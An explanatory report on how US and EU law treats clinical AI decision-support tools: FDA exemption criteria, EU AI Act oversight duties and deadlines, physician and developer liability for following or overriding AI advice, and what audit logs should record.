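A clinician cannot review the basis for a recommendation if she has no time to read it. The FDA therefore does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions, and argues that urgency increases automation bias. It supports this claim with one 2004 conference paper, published by an aeronautics institute. Trials such as Qazi's now provide better evidence that doctors accept wrong advice, but they did not test the effect of urgency.

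In the FDA's examples, a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can avoid regulation, but one that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours generally cannot. Deoras said that some 24-hour predictions might still avoid regulation, and that use in intensive care does not automatically make software a device. According to an analysis in the National Law Review, the 2026 guidance moved most of its discussion of urgency to the independent-review criterion but left at least one reference to it under the criterion on supporting judgement, perhaps by oversight.

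A program that listed pneumonia and a clot for the doctor of the 58-year-old woman with a cough to consider could be exempt from regulation as a medical device. A program that used the same model to detect clots and sound an alarm would probably count as a device. The developer's stated purpose can therefore matter as much as the model.

The FDA has also relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. Under its 2022 guidance, only software that offered a list of options could be exempt. Covington's *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (2026) reports the objection that this forced developers to invent choices where guidelines clearly supported one option. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules. Such software is still legally a device, but in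 practice its developer does not need FDA clearance.

The exception covers a program that gives one diagnosis when the alternatives are highly improbable. It would not cover a program that listed only pneumonia for the woman's doctor, because a clot was still a realistic possibility. The guidance includes examples but no general way to decide when only one option is appropriate. Requiring a list may not have protected patients much, since the radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues followed wrong advice most often when it came as a ranked list.

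### The FDA's plans for generative AI

On 18 August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering two measures of risk: how autonomously a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Devices range from a health risk score that only informs to a system that prescribes drugs by itself. The FDA is also considering an evaluation like the one hospitals use to credential physicians. The agency might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the developer monitors the product more closely afterwards.

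Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA asked separately about AI agents that take several steps with fewer chances for human review. That question would matter for a workflow in which the AI orders tests and clinicians see only flagged cases.

The paper creates no new requirements. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reported on 3 November that the agency had received hundreds of comments. The FDA plans to issue formal guidance, but until it does, the four criteria apply to language models as they do to other software.

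### Human oversight in the European Union

Human review does not exempt an AI system from the requirements of the EU's AI Act. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret and override the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires a hospital that uses such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

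Awareness of automation bias may not be enough, since wrong advice still misled the trained physicians in Qazi's first trial. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a duty on providers does not adequately address the causes of automation bias, which include the setting in which people use a system. A provider can supply a clear display, for example, but the hospital decides how many cases each doctor must review in an hour.

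Medical software must also comply with the EU's Medical Device Regulation. Under its current rules, most software that informs diagnosis or treatment needs an assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. AI software that needs this assessment is also high-risk under the AI Act. The notified body can check compliance with both laws in one procedure.

Industry groups wanted to meet the AI requirements through the device rules alone. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describes amendments that the European Parliament adopted in March 2026 to move medical devices to a part of the Act where most of its requirements do not apply directly. The final "omnibus", a law that amended the AI Act in July 2026, left them where they were, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains. It did postpone the dates:

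| High-risk AI | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems (Annex III of the Act) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, including medical devices (Annex I, section A) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Medical devices therefore normally have until 2 August 2028. IPN notes that some may also fall under Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients, and the earlier date could apply to those.

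Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* mentions a grace period for systems already on the market. These systems generally don't have to meet the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Developers often replace the language model inside a product, so they will need to know whether a new model counts as a significant change.

### Following wrong advice and overriding right advice

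Neither the US exemption nor the EU oversight duty determines who pays when a patient is injured. A patient who sues a clinician for negligence must generally show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague and that this caused the injury. Courts have decided very few cases about AI advice. Mello and Guha's *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024) draws mainly on about fifty US cases in which software of any kind played a part in a physical injury.

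Price, Gerke and Cohen worked through the possibilities under US law in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The patient comes to harm in four situations:

| The AI recommends | The physician | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | Rejects the advice | Liable |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows the advice | Not liable |
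| Unusual care, which is right for this patient | Rejects the advice | Not liable |
| Unusual care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows the advice | Liable |

Liability depends on whether the physician gave standard care, not on whether the AI was right. Her safest course legally is to use AI only to confirm what she would have done anyway, which wastes its best suggestions. The standard could also change. If most clinicians come to use an AI audit, a patient might sue a clinician for working without one.

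Jurors may be more tolerant of AI advice than this analysis suggests. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked 2,000 US adults to judge physicians whose treatment decision had harmed a patient. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged physicians more favourably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, participants showed no similar preference for physicians who rejected the advice and gave standard care.

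A clinician who overrides a correct AI warning is in a weaker legal position. Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues tested this in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), in which 1,334 US adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, about 73% sided with the patient if the AI had found the bleed, and 50% if the AI had missed it too. Telling participants how often the AI raised false alarms reduced the effect. The participants read short summaries and did not deliberate as a jury, so the percentages are a poor guide to real verdicts.

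That reminder about false alarms matters because courts see a biased sample of flags. In the earlier invented example, an audit raised 215 flags, of which 80 marked real errors and 135 were false alarms. A clinician who dismissed one of the 135 would have been right, and nobody would have sued her. Lawsuits come from the 80, where the dismissed flag looks like an obvious warning in hindsight. A clinician who fears being sued may accept every flag, even those that would make a correct diagnosis worse.

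### Signing without reading

A clinician who signs advice normally adopts it as her own, so not having read it is a poor defence. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a US health insurer, signed off denials of payment that software had prepared in batches. Over two months they denied more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of the process, and patients sued. Although the case concerns insurance rather than treatment, similar records could show how long a doctor had an AI's draft open.

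The patient would still have to prove that reading the draft would have prevented the injury. In US and English courts, this usually means showing that it more likely than not would have. Suppose a hospital has tested its clinicians with planted errors. If they caught 70% of errors like the one in question, the result would support the patient's claim. If they caught only 30%, the clinician could argue that she would probably have missed the error even if she had read the draft. That result would then be evidence against the hospital, because it relied on a review that it knew usually missed such errors.

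Patients can also sue the software's maker. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a surgeon wanted a patient's oxygen monitored continuously after an operation, but the order in the hospital's software specified a check at a set time. The patient suffered brain damage, and a US federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to go ahead. The case did not involve AI, but an AI-drafted order that looks right at a glance could lead to the same kind of mistake.

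The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A patient has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and in some technically complex cases they can presume that the product was defective.

### The objection to nominal reviewers

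Madeleine Clare Elish called the human operator in an automated system a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and its makers, although the operator may have had little control.

The 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car that was driving itself killed a pedestrian, is a common example. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber. The safety driver, who had been looking away from the road, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

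A clinician could be held responsible for a result she had little chance to check. The developer chooses the model and the display, and the hospital sets the threshold for flags and the number of cases per shift. If she has one minute to approve each reasoning record, she cannot check it against a long patient file, but her name is on the result. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green found that people often cannot perform the oversight that such policies expect of them, and argued that requiring it can make a flawed system look acceptable.

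One argument for holding the reviewing clinician responsible is that senior doctors already answer for the work of trainees, and that a patient needs an identifiable person to hold responsible. The prospect of blame also gives the clinician a reason to read carefully. But a supervising doctor knows her trainee and can supervise him more closely, and the threat of a lawsuit cannot help a reviewer find an error that the record does not reveal.

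Others accept that the problem is real and want the law to examine how much control the reviewer had. European law already does this for credit scoring. In the *SCHUFA* case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score a German company calculated automatically for banks could itself be an automated decision under data protection law if the bank relied heavily on it, even though the bank made the final choice. With a similar aim, Article 26 of the AI Act requires that overseers have real authority. A hospital that gave its doctors one minute per case would struggle to show that they had that authority.

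In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price point out that a human can serve purposes other than correcting errors, such as treating the affected person with dignity. They want policymakers to specify the purpose and give the human the means to fulfil it. A clinician whose role is to discuss treatment with the patient should then not be liable for missing a mistake in the AI's diagnosis.

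A more radical answer is to drop the clinician's signature where it adds nothing. The American Medical Association has argued since 2019 that developers of autonomous AI should accept liability for its failures, and Digital Diagnostics, whose system screens people with diabetes for eye damage, has said it does. Developer liability could suit retained cases, which no clinician reads. It is harder to apply to flagged cases, where the final decision combines the AI's work and the clinician's.

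### What a log must contain

Courts and hospitals can judge how much control a clinician had only if the system recorded what she saw and did. For the woman with a cough, a useful log would contain at least the following:

| Entry | In this case | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The notes and file as they stood, with nothing about surgery | Whether the AI had the relevant fact |
| Version | The model, prompt, rules, guideline edition and flag threshold in use | Whether an update caused the error or has since fixed it |
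| Reasoning record | Pneumonia first, a clot second, "no recent surgery" as evidence against the clot | What the clinician could have read |
| Flags shown | Two flags, with the times at which they appeared and she opened them | Whether the warnings reached her |
| Action and reason | She ordered a scan because the patient had had a knee operation | What her review added |
| Outcome | The scan result and final diagnosis | Whether the flags were right |

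Proposed designs do not always include all of this. Alu and Oluwadare list fields for the time, user, session, question, patient data, retrieved sources, chain of inference and final output, but none for the model version, the flags shown or the clinician's action. A log with these fields could help explain a bad recommendation but not why a clinician accepted it.

The design protects the log against tampering. The software computes a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry, and stores it on a ledger that several institutions share. The entry cannot be recovered from its hash, so the hospital must also keep the original data. It must also store the AI's output, because running the same model again may give a different answer, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version.

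At Penda Health, it was unclear whether a clinician had seen the alerts about an infant who died, and why other clinicians had rejected the AI's advice. A record of the flags shown and the clinician's reason for rejecting advice would have filled both gaps. Clinicians could choose a reason, such as "patient declined" or "already treated", from a short list in a few seconds. Dinc and Ardic also recommend monitoring the number of alerts and how often clinicians override them, which could reveal an excessive workload before anyone is hurt.

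The AI Act requires hospitals that use high-risk systems to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. Patients can often sue years after an injury, so a hospital that deleted its logs after six months could lose the only evidence that a clinician had good reason to overrule the AI.
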